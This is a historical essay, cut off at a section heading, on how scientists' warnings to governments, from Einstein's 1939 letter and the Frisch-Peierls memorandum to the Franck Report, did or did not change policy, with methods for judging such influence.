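# When technical insiders' warnings to governments about their own field changed policy

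## What counts as an insider's warning, and how can its effect on policy be judged?

Scientists and engineers often learn of a technology's dangers before anyone in government does, because they build or study it. Since 1939, some of them have warned presidents, ministers, legislators and funding agencies. Physicists wrote about atomic bombs, biologists about altered microbes, and staff of AI companies about the systems they were training. Some governments then passed a law, signed a treaty or changed the conditions attached to research money. Others did nothing, or did what they had already planned to do. These outcomes are easy to confuse, because a government may pass a law after a warning for unrelated reasons.

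In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) treat a warning of war as an attempt to persuade, and ask why officials notice and largely accept some warnings but ignore, disbelieve or fail to act on others. Warnings about a technology raise the same question, with the complication that the person giving the warning usually works on that technology.

### The parts of a warning

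In an invented example, a metallurgist at a company that makes railway tank cars finds that the steel in its newest model turns brittle in hard frost, so a full car could split open in a minor collision. The transport ministry does not know this. She also sits on the ministry's advisory committee on rail safety, and in October she sends the committee a memorandum to pass on to the minister. She asks him to keep the new cars off lines through towns until spring, because people who live beside the track could die.

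The metallurgist is an *insider*, someone whose work in a field gives them knowledge of its dangers that officials and the public lack. Her *request*, the specific action she asks a government to take or refrain from, is the ban until spring. The *channel* is the route a warning takes. Hers was an advisory committee, but she might have used her company's chain of command, a private meeting, a conference or an open letter. *Framing* is how she presents the danger. She presented it as a matter of public safety, but she could have made it one of national security by writing that a burst tanker would cut the army's fuel supply. Her *institutional position*, where she stands in relation to the decision, is that of a company employee who is also an official adviser.

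All of these can change while the facts about the steel stay the same, and there is some evidence that they matter. On requests, Meyer (2020) argues in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that officials respond better to a warning they can act on the same day, and better still to one with a range of options. He thinks the Imperial College model of the coronavirus epidemic had so much effect in Britain partly because it gave ministers a sense of how death rates might develop under each policy being discussed. He also points out that a warner who proposes something officials consider politically impossible loses credibility.

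How a warning is framed can affect who listens. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews a study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress. The study found that public attention to AI drew legislators' attention when people discussed economics, but not when they discussed ethics. The finding concerns the public rather than experts, so it applies to insiders only by analogy. The channel an insider uses and the position they hold largely determine the consequences they face for giving a warning. In 2020 the US Navy relieved Captain Brett Crozier of command after he copied too many people into a warning about COVID-19 spreading aboard his aircraft carrier.

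### Four levels of effect

A warning must first *reach* the person who decides, and many do not; the committee's secretary might file the metallurgist's memorandum and forget it. If the minister does read it, he may *discuss* it with his officials. He may then make a decision that *matches* the request, and order the cars off the lines through towns. But suppose the ministry's own inspectors had found the same cracks in September and drafted the same ban. Her warning would then have reached the minister, been discussed and matched the decision without affecting it. *Counterfactual influence* is the part of a policy that would not have come about, or not at that time, without the warning. Timing is included because a ban imposed in November rather than the following March protects people who live beside the track during the winter.

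Scholars of how governments use research draw a similar distinction. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) reserves the term "instrumental use" for cases in which a study leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, and calls it "symbolic use" when officials cite research to justify views they already hold. The main risk in judging a warning's effect is mistaking symbolic use for influence, because in both cases the official has read the warning, quotes it in public and does what it recommends.

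The levels also do not always build on one another, because a warning can lead to a policy quite different from the one the insider asked for. The minister might read the memorandum, reject the ban and order the steelmakers to develop a better alloy. That decision does not match the request, but he would not have made it without the warning.

### How historians look for counterfactual influence

Historians cannot observe what a government would have decided without a warning, so they judge its effect from dated documents. They use minutes to establish who attended a meeting and which papers they had, and compare successive drafts of a memorandum to find when an idea was added. If a figure that appears only in a metallurgist's memorandum turns up in a minister's draft order two days later, the minister or his staff probably took it from her. Minutes are weaker evidence of why officials acted,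 because officials write them to record the reasons they agreed on, which may not be the reasons that persuaded them.

Checking the order of events is the easiest test, and often the one that does the most damage to claims that a warning changed policy. A decision made before the warning cannot have resulted from it. The date of signature can mislead, because ministers often settle a matter weeks before they sign anything, so the historian has to establish when the other options were ruled out.

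A more informative test compares the same people using different channels. Suppose the metallurgist wrote to a newspaper in August without result, then went through the committee in October and got her ban. Her knowledge and reputation were the same both times, so the channel is a likelier explanation for the different outcomes. But other changes between August and October could also explain them, such as the first frost, a derailment abroad or a new minister.

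The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and international policy, lists further steps for studying groups of experts. These are to identify the members and their beliefs, trace what they did, show their influence on decision-makers at several dates, look for credible alternatives that their influence ruled out, and test other explanations for what the officials did. Haas also recommends comparing countries where the group was active with countries where it was not, and the years when it was active with the years before and after. He calls these methods "straightforward but painstaking", and missing documents hamper the work for most insiders' warnings.

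Haas's essay is best known for the idea of an *epistemic community*, a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy aim. Haas expects such networks to matter most when officials are uncertain and have no strong views of their own. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that the idea had developed little since and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists. That narrow focus is not a problem here. The idea is useful because the famous signatory of a letter may belong to a network whose other members were briefing officials at the same time.

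John Kingdon, another political scientist, emphasised timing. In 1984, he described three streams that run separately through government: problems that officials recognise, solutions that specialists have worked out, and the politics of the day. A *policy window* is an "often fleeting opportunity", in the words of DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, to join them. Even a sound warning may achieve nothing if it arrives outside one.

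Policy windows sometimes open after a *focusing event*, an accident, attack or demonstration that suddenly draws official attention to a danger. Signé cites work by Birkland in which the effect of such an event depended on how clear its causes and harms were, on existing public interest, and on whether organised groups were ready to use it. Signé also stresses that many issues that reach the agenda never lead to an adopted policy. A focusing event also makes it harder to divide credit for a policy change. If a tank car splits open in November and a ban follows in December, the accident alone may have caused the ban. Or the ministry may have acted within weeks only because it already had the metallurgist's proposal on file.

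### Direct and indirect influence

A warning can affect policy indirectly as well as through a particular decision. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, follow the historian James Voorhees in distinguishing direct influence on state policy from indirect influence on "the climate of opinion in which policy is made". In the invented case, the minister might refuse the ban while the memorandum circulates among railway engineers and insurers. Six years later, brittle steel is a familiar worry, and a different minister adopts a cold-weather standard without having heard of the metallurgist.

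Indirect influence of this sort is real, and for some insiders it may be most of what they achieve. It is also much easier to claim than to refute, since almost any later policy can be attributed to a changed climate of opinion. The claim becomes testable when someone can say which officials picked up the idea, from whom, and roughly when it began to appear in their own papers. Without these details, it deserves less credit than a documented effect on a single decision.

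### Two sources of error

Warnings that led to a law are remembered as part of that law's history, while ignored ones survive, if at all, in files that no one has reason to read. The success rate among well-known warnings is therefore higher than the rate among all warnings.

The literature on war instead favours accurate warnings that were ignored. Meyer, whose research covered cases from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, found that writers tend to overestimate how many warnings officials received and underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone. They typically portray the warner as truthful and prescient and the leader as ignorant or self-interested. Both habits favour warnings followed by dramatic events and leave out those followed by neither action nor disaster, including warnings that were wrong. A fair count would need to include these.

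The other error comes from relying on participants, who know much more about their own efforts than about other people's, so even an honest memoir is likely to overstate its author's part. This is a serious problem for studying insiders' warnings, because participants wrote much of the record. Kraft and colleagues note that several accounts of the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, come from people in or close to the movement, while many of the government papers that could be used to check them remain classified.

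Surveys have the same problem. Landry and colleagues asked social scientists at 55 Canadian universities how their research had been used over the previous five years. They used a six-step scale, from researchers sending results to practitioners up to practitioners applying them. Of 1,229 respondents, 361 (29%) did not reach the lowest step and 412 (33%) reported reaching the top. The answers came only from the researchers, and "sometimes" was enough to count as success. We cannot tell from the survey whether or how much they exaggerated, but a third is probably best read as an upper limit.

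### What experiments with Brazilian mayors found

In an experiment, unlike in archival work, researchers can give information to randomly chosen officials, withhold it from others, and compare what the two groups do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment with local governments in Brazil, run through the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association to which most Brazilian local governments belong.

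In one of their two experiments, the one on beliefs, 764 officials guessed how much an early-childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Almost half of the officials were mayors. Each received 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could bid some of them to learn the result of a real study. The researchers estimated that the average bid was worth about $36. On average, officials who learned a result moved their guess towards it, though about a quarter did not change their guess at all. They gave larger studies more weight, but the difference was smaller than statistics would justify. A Colombian study had nearly eleven times as many subjects as a Jamaican one, and the officials gave it 1.8 times as much weight relative to their prior belief, whereas an ideal reasoner under simple assumptions would have given it nearly eleven times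 as much.

The other experiment measured policy. At a convention for newly elected mayors in late 2016, the researchers invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on studies of letters that remind people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent such letters.

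Keen mayors were presumably more likely to attend, so comparing attendees with non-attendees would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and divided the difference by the attendance rate. They estimated that attending the session raised the use of reminders by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of 31.7% in the uninvited group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 20 points. Being invited raised the use of reminders by roughly four points on average, whether or not the mayor attended.

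This directly measures counterfactual influence, and it is evidence that officials sometimes act on what experts tell them. It applies only partly to warnings about danger. Reminder letters are cheap and easy to send, offend few people, and bring in money for the mayor who sends them. An insider who warns of a danger usually asks an official to give something up, perhaps a weapon or an industry's growth, and often has no trials to cite because the harm has not happened yet.

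The mayors' sources also differed from typical insiders. The mayors heard from reputable universities at a conference run by an organisation they trusted, and Hjort and colleagues caution that the same findings might have been received differently from another source. Insiders tend to have a job, a grant or an employer's interests at stake, and Meyer observes that officials learn to look for the interest behind a claim. Hjort and colleagues also cannot rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked as well. Finally, an average over hundreds of municipalities is weak evidence about one president's one-time decision.

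### Timeline of the cases

- **August 1939:** Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of atomic bombs.
- **March 1940:** Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in Birmingham, write a memorandum for the British government on a uranium bomb.
- **June and July 1945:** Scientists in the US bomb project submit the Franck Report and sign the Szilard petition, both on the use of the bomb.
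- **1945 to 1946:** Atomic scientists campaign in Washington over who should control atomic energy.
- **October 1949 to January 1950:** Scientific advisers report on the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman decides on it.
- **July 1957:** Twenty-two scientists from ten countries hold the first Pugwash conference, an early forum for *unofficial diplomacy*: talks between private citizens of rival states who can report to their governments but cannot commit them.
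- **February 1975:** Biologists meet at Asilomar, California, to discuss gene-splicing experiments, some of them under a *moratorium*, an agreed or ordered temporary halt.
- **From 2011:** Biologists dispute *dual-use research* on viruses, work with a useful purpose whose results could also cause serious harm.
- **2023 to 2025:** Researchers and staff at *frontier AI companies*, which train models at or near the highest level of capability then available, issue public warnings.
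- **2023 to 2026:** Companies and researchers demonstrate to officials what AI models can do.
- **2026:** AI company staff ask the US government for the means to slow development.

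## Why did physicists' warnings of 1939 and 1940 lead governments to act?

In late 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron hits it. This *fission* releases millions of times more energy than any chemical reaction, along with two or three new neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a *chain reaction*. Physicists confirmed the extra neutrons within weeks (Reed 2020, *Piles of piles*). A slow, controlled chain reaction could generate power, and a fast one might be an explosive. Germany, where fission was discovered, still had many able physicists and now controlled the uranium mines of Czechoslovakia. Most of the physicists who first pressed the US government to act had come from Europe.

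The physicists first approached the US Navy. In March 1939, George Pegram of Columbia University arranged for the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi to brief naval officials. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of 1945, reports that the navy only expressed interest and asked to be kept informed. In July, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked whether the navy could pay for experiments. A naval adviser told him that the navy had almost no way to support such research.

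### Einstein's letter and the first $6,000

The letter to Roosevelt began as a plan to warn Belgium. In July 1939, Szilard calculated that uranium combined with graphite would probably sustain a chain reaction. He and another Hungarian, Eugene Wigner, then worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard recalled in *America 1938 through November 1940* (1967) that he remembered Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so he and Wigner drove to Long Island to see him. According to Szilard, Einstein had never heard of the possibility of a chain reaction, but he quickly saw what it implied and agreed to write to a Belgian cabinet minister he knew.

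Szilard doubted that this was the right approach and asked for advice. An acquaintance sent him to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked for Roosevelt's administration. Sachs advised him not to bother with government departments and offered to deliver a letter from Einstein to the president in person. Szilard was unsure how much a president would read about uranium, so he drafted a long version and a short one. Einstein signed the long one, dated 2 August 1939. Szilard had the technical knowledge but was little known outside physics, so he needed Einstein's reputation and Sachs's access to the president.

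Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable, that Germany had stopped selling uranium, and that German physicists were working on it. Szilard was more tentative in the technical note that went with the letter, the *Memorandum of Leo Szilard* (1939). Research so far had dealt with chain reactions that used slowed neutrons, and he called it an open question whether fast neutrons would work. If they did, he thought the bombs would probably be too heavy for an aircraft, though a boat could carry one into a port. He wanted the United States to acquire a stock of ore, and he wanted a large experiment funded, perhaps by private donors or industry.

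Sachs saw Roosevelt on 11 October. The US Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter* attributes the two-month delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe. Szilard, however, recalled that Sachs still had the letter in September, and that the physicists gave him two more weeks before they would try someone else. Szilard was closer to events, but his frustration at being kept waiting may have affected his account. At the meeting, Sachs read aloud from his own covering letter. Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but over breakfast the next morning he agreed that the subject was worth exploring. The Nuclear Museum quotes him as telling Sachs that the aim was to "see the Nazis don't blow us up". If the quotation is accurate, he understood the warning as a matter of national security.

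Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium, made up of Lyman Briggs, who directed the Bureau of Standards, and one officer each from the army and navy. It met on 21 October with Szilard, Wigner and a third Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller. The physicists had planned to ask only for official approval, which would help them raise private money. When the army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much they needed, Szilard said $2,000 for graphite, and perhaps $6,000 with later experiments. Adamson replied with a long speech arguing that morale, not weapons, wins wars. Wigner politely observed that in that case the army's budget could perhaps be cut, and Adamson told them they could have the $2,000.

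The government's $6,000 did not arrive until February 1940. Szilard recalled that between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium. He got a second meeting by telling the White House, through Einstein and Sachs, that he would publish his calculations unless the government took an interest. Later, Briggs opened a meeting of a new technical subcommittee by announcing that the subcommittee would be dissolved that day. Szilard and Fermi were members but not US citizens, and Briggs feared a congressional investigation if the government spent heavily on their advice and the work failed.

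### A bomb that needed kilograms, not tons

Szilard's graphite system could produce power but not an efficient bomb. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7% uranium-235, which splits readily. Slowing the neutrons overcomes this problem but takes time. In a bomb, the heat would burst the container and stop the reaction once it had released about as much energy as an ordinary explosive.

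Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, found a way round this. In 1939, Peierls had published a formula for the *critical mass*, the smallest amount of material in which fission produces neutrons as fast as they escape through the surface. He had not put numbers into it. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), he expected the critical mass of ordinary uranium to be tons. In early 1940, Frisch asked him what would happen with pure uranium-235.

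The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* estimated that a neutron in pure uranium-235 would travel 2.6 centimetres on average before hitting a nucleus, and that almost every hit would cause fission. Under its assumptions, the critical radius was 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and, at 15 grams per cubic centimetre, weighs roughly 600 grams. The memorandum suggested about one kilogram for a bomb. The neutrons did not need slowing down, so each generation would follow the last within billionths of a second, and a large share of the uranium could split before the bomb blew itself apart.

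The critical mass of uranium-235 is about 46 kilograms, far more than Frisch and Peierls calculated, because they had greatly overestimated how readily a fast neutron splits a nucleus. Their formula cubed this error. If fission is half as likely, the neutron travels twice as far, the critical radius doubles, and the mass rises eightfold. But an aircraft could also carry 46 kilograms, so their main conclusion still held. They had also told their readers that the critical size was the one uncertain figure.

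The memorandum was also more specific than the American letter about what the government should do. Frisch and Peierls named a method for separating uranium-235 and estimated that about 100,000 tubes could produce 100 grams a day. In the plain-language part, they argued that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb and that the best reply was the threat of a similar one. They therefore thought Britain should start production as soon as possible. Meanwhile, it could separate a small sample and measure the critical size. Officials could take that first step at once, and Meyer thinks a warning is more effective when it includes such a step. Frisch and Peierls also warned that the bomb would kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it.

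*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) describes how the memorandum led to the MAUD Committee. Frisch and Peierls gave it to Marcus Oliphant, their head of department, who sent it to Henry Tizard, the chairman of a government committee on air warfare. Tizard asked the physicist George Thomson to form a group to investigate, which became the MAUD Committee. The committee's rules excluded Frisch and Peierls because they were refugees, but Thomson made them consultants.

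This channel was less prestigious than a meeting with the president, but it reached people who could check the calculation. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, sat on the committee. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) records that he knew of an American measurement showing fission to be much less likely than Frisch and Peierls had assumed, and realised that their estimate of the critical mass was too low. The committee revised the figure upwards and continued its work.

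The *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), completed that July, states that the members began with "more skepticism than belief" but came to think that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would make a bomb equivalent to 1,800 tons of TNT. They estimated that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They asked the British government to give the work the highest priority and to extend its collaboration with the United States.

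### How the British report changed minds in Washington

In the United States, Roosevelt had placed the Uranium Committee under the National Defense Research Committee, headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush was not convinced that a bomb was practical. In the spring of 1941, a National Academy of Sciences review group under the physicist Arthur Compton wrote in its *Report of the Uranium Committee* that fission was unlikely to have military importance within two years. James Conant, Bush's close colleague, had argued for shelving the project until after the war.

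A draft of the British report reached Bush and Conant in July, and Oliphant came to the United States that summer to argue the case in person. By September, Conant had changed his mind. The Nuclear Museum (2014) quotes him as saying that he now had before him plans for "a definite, highly effective weapon", and that if anyone was going to make it, the United States had to be first.

On 9 October 1941, Bush briefed Roosevelt on the British findings. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but to come back for permission before starting production. Compton's group, which was still checking the British conclusions, reported on 6 November that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50–100 million, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush announced a reorganised and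 larger programme just before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. Roosevelt approved the report in a handwritten note on 19 January 1942.

### Did the letter start the Manhattan Project?

The spending record does not fit the popular account that Einstein wrote to Roosevelt and Roosevelt then launched the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. The first three figures below come from Smyth, and the last is the total of the contracts listed in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942).

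| Date | US government money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | Materials, mainly graphite, for Columbia |
| November 1940 | $40,000 | One-year contract with Columbia |
| November 1941 | About $300,000 | All sixteen projects approved by then |
| March 1942 | About $2.6 million | Contracts listed in Bush's report |

Uranium was still a minor project in November 1941, two years after Sachs's visit. By then, one wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had an approved budget of several million dollars.

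The historian Alex Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without Einstein's letter. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from someone else, and the government might have set up something like the Uranium Committee anyway. By early 1941 the committee had failed to persuade Bush and his colleagues that a bomb was worth trying to build. Wellerstein thinks that without the push from Britain, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945. He attributes the popular story partly to the government, which slipped the letter into many early copies of Smyth's report. It was harder to object to the bomb if a famous pacifist had thought it necessary.

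The letter did have some effect. Five days before the committee's first meeting, Szilard had asked Union Carbide for about $2,000 worth of graphite, but the company would only sell it to him. The government's $6,000 therefore met a need for funding. It paid for measurements showing that graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than physicists had thought. This strengthened the case for reactors, which later made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. The letter may have brought that work forward by some months, but the decision to expand the programme came two years later, on other evidence.

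It is hard to say which part of the approach to Roosevelt worked. Going to the president seems to have mattered, because the navy had given Szilard and Fermi almost nothing and Roosevelt set up a committee. But the appeal to Roosevelt also carried Einstein's name, and Germany had invaded Poland by the time it reached him.

There is a stronger case that the MAUD report changed American policy. Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt four weeks before his own reviewers had finished, so the reviewers' conclusions cannot have prompted the meeting. But American opinion was moving in the same direction. Bush's committee had approved another $267,000 for uranium research in July 1941 on the strength of Compton's first report, and new measurements of uranium-235 were encouraging. Smyth also points out that Compton's group reached its conclusions without seeing the British report. Without that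 report, the Americans might still have decided to pursue a bomb, but later, and a delay of even a year would have meant no bomb before the war ended.

### The German programme

Both warnings asked a government to acquire a weapon before an enemy did. Officials who were at war, or expected to be, could accept this much more easily than a request to give something up. Szilard had far less success in 1945, when he tried to restrain the bomb's use.

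The fear behind the requests was reasonable in 1939. German scientists had warned their own government first, and they got a faster official response than Szilard did. Reed describes two separate letters about the uses of nuclear energy in April 1939, one to the education ministry and one to the War Office. Within weeks, a conference in Berlin recommended banning uranium exports, and the army took over the research within days of the outbreak of war.

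Germany's uranium project did not lead to a bomb. In December 1941, with its forces stalled outside Moscow and the economy under strain, the German army sharply cut the project's funding. In June 1942, according to *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb was possible in principle but unrealistic in the time available. Yet at least one German estimate of the uranium-235 needed was far below a ton. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) mentions a report to the army that spring which put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms, close to Compton's range. A small critical mass helped to persuade the British and American governments, but it was not enough to commit the German government, which needed results sooner and had fewer resources to spare.

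The Allies knew little about the German atomic programme. In March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that they might be in a race, but that he had no information about the enemy's programme and had taken no definite steps to get any. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapon and was far behind even on reactors. The Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Race for the Atomic Bomb* quotes Einstein as telling *Newsweek* after the war that he would not have acted if he had known the Germans would fail.

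## Why did the Franck Report and the Szilard petition fail to change how the atomic bomb was used?

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the danger that had sent Leo Szilard to Einstein in 1939, but the Manhattan Project continued. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, had written in a report for President Truman's first full briefing on 25 April that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", and that he expected the first bomb to be ready around 1 August (quoted in Burr, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, 2005).

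Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory building the bomb, was still racing to finish, but the pace had slowed at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had worked on reactors and plutonium. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, notes that this left the Chicago scientists freer to think about the future. They produced the two best-known warnings of that summer, the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, which both asked the government to hold back a weapon that was almost ready.

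### The Byrnes meeting and the decision of 1 June

Szilard first tried to reach Truman through James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to appoint secretary of state, and took him a memorandum in late May. Byrnes flatly refused to pass it on, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Byrnes held no public office at the time, but he was the president's personal representative on the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy. He was therefore one of the few people who could have argued Szilard's case to the committee, which made its recommendation only days later.

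Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, chaired the Interim Committee, and his assistant George Harrison stood in when he was away. The committee's members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen the early American work on the bomb, and Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy. A Scientific Panel of four physicists advised the committee: Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos; Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory; Enrico Fermi; and Ernest Lawrence.

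On 31 May the committee agreed that the best target would be an important war plant with many workers, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Over lunch that day, members discussed demonstrating the bomb first and rejected the idea, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*. On 1 June the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June.

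Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's findings on 2 June. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, then chaired a group of seven scientists, including Szilard, that studied the bomb's political consequences. They finished their report on 11 June, ten days after the committee made the recommendation the report opposed.

### What the Franck Report argued

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the claim that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. British scientists already knew most of what the Americans knew, and Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would not help, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had deposits.

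The Franck Report argued that having more bombs than a rival would not make the United States safe. An enemy who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first, perhaps with bombs hidden in American cities and set off at the same time. The United States had more to lose from such an attack than a country whose factories were spread out, because its industry and population were concentrated in a few places. Franck and his colleagues estimated that an attacker with ten tons of nuclear explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. Without an international agreement, the only effective protection they could think of was to scatter the country's main industries and the people of its largest cities, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

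Franck and his colleagues believed that other governments would want an agreement to control atomic weapons as much as the United States did, and that only distrust stood in the way. If the United States built the bomb in secret and dropped it on a city without warning, they argued, other countries would find it hard to believe that it wanted to abolish such weapons. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to renounce the weapon if others joined in supervising it. They did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, perhaps after an ultimatum, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

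This part of the Franck Report's argument assumed that an international agreement was possible. If it was not, the report considered the case for using the bomb early even weaker, because the bomb's first appearance would start the arms race. The report argued that the United States would do better to stay quiet and let other countries guess whether the bomb worked. It could spend the next five or six years learning to make explosive material from ordinary uranium and thorium, which would allow a much larger stockpile. But the report conceded that waiting might be a mistake if Congress would not pay for this work without seeing a demonstration.

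The scientists' advice on demonstrating the bomb depended on a political judgement about the Soviet Union, which they said they had no special authority to make. Their firmest request was that the country's political leaders decide on the bomb's use as a question of long-range national policy, with international control as the aim.

The Franck Report suggested two methods of international control. An international board could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to separate explosive material on a large scale, though this would also prevent nuclear power. Or countries could produce as much as they liked while inspectors tracked every pound of uranium mined. The report also mentioned a proposal to dilute the purified material with other isotopes, so that a country would need two or three years to make it usable in bombs again. It insisted on inspection whatever the method, because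 no country could stake its existence on another's signature.

Most of the Franck Report is about American security, although Vaynman describes the government as dismissing the scientists' moral concerns. The report compares the bomb with poison gas, which the United States held and did not use, and refers to the killing of civilians, but it mainly warns of a surprise attack on American cities. The scientists had framed their warning in terms that a secretary of war could be expected to take seriously.

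### How accurate was the forecast?

The Franck Report predicted that once the United States had revealed the bomb, other countries might take three or four years to overcome its head start and eight to ten years to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and 23 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The four-year estimate was therefore nearly right, if overcoming the head start meant building a first bomb.

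The Soviet test strongly supports the Franck Report's claim that the American monopoly would be short. It gives weaker support to the report's reasoning, which relied on the ability of Soviet scientists, because Soviet spies had supplied information about the American design. The test also cannot settle whether a surprise attack made the arms race worse, since nobody knows what Stalin would have done after a demonstration. *Why the United States Did Not Demonstrate the Bomb's Power* (Yoshida and von Hippel, 2016) suggests that his paranoia might have led to the same race.

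The scientists were much less accurate about the bomb itself. They expected that in ten years a bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, and they described the first ones as small and inefficient. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki two months later had a force of about 21,000 tons. This error affected their argument, because they doubted the first bombs would be powerful enough to break Japan's will to fight. Los Alamos designed the bomb, and Groves's rule that people should know only what their jobs required may have kept better figures from the Chicago scientists.

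### The Scientific Panel's reply

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give it to Stimson. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) says that an aide told him, untruthfully, that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton had attached a covering note in which he criticised the report for leaving out the lives that using the bomb would probably save. He also objected that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. He still urged Stimson to study the report.

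The War Department asked the Scientific Panel for its opinion. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the panel's one-page reply of 16 June, began with two aims, to improve international relations and to save American lives. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, reported that their fellow scientists were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others, who cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon, thought using it at once would save lives and improve the prospects for peace. The panel sided with the second group and concluded that it could "see no acceptable alternative to direct military use."

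Yoshida and von Hippel point out that the panel had changed the purpose of the demonstration. Franck's group wanted one for the Allies, to prepare for arms control after the war. The panel instead considered whether a demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, and rejected the idea because its members could not think of one that would. They may have been right, but they did not address the Franck Report's main argument.

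The panel did want the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask how they might cooperate. Its members also wrote that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised, even though they gave firm advice on its military use.

On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its earlier recommendation. It also proposed that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb at the coming conference of Allied leaders in Potsdam, near Berlin. This was the closest the committee came to accepting one of the scientists' requests, but the scientists deserve little credit for it. Burr's documents show that on 31 May the committee had already discussed informing the Soviet Union, and that Stimson and Truman had talked about it on 6 June.

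### Bard's dissent

Six days later, one of the committee's members disagreed in writing. Bard (1945), in *Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy*, asked for much less than Franck's group had. He wanted Japan to have some warning, perhaps two or three days, before the United States used the bomb. He suspected the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that after the Potsdam conference, American envoys could meet Japanese representatives on the China coast, tell them about the bomb and about Soviet intentions, and offer whatever assurances Truman was willing to give about the emperor. Bard wrote that nobody could say whether this would work and that "the only way to find out is to try it out."

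Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson on 28 June, and the plan did not change. Bard left his post on 1 July. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, repeats a 1958 account that Bard then went to the White House and argued with Truman that an invasion would be unnecessary. That meeting may never have happened. Burr notes that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial.

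### Could a demonstration have worked?

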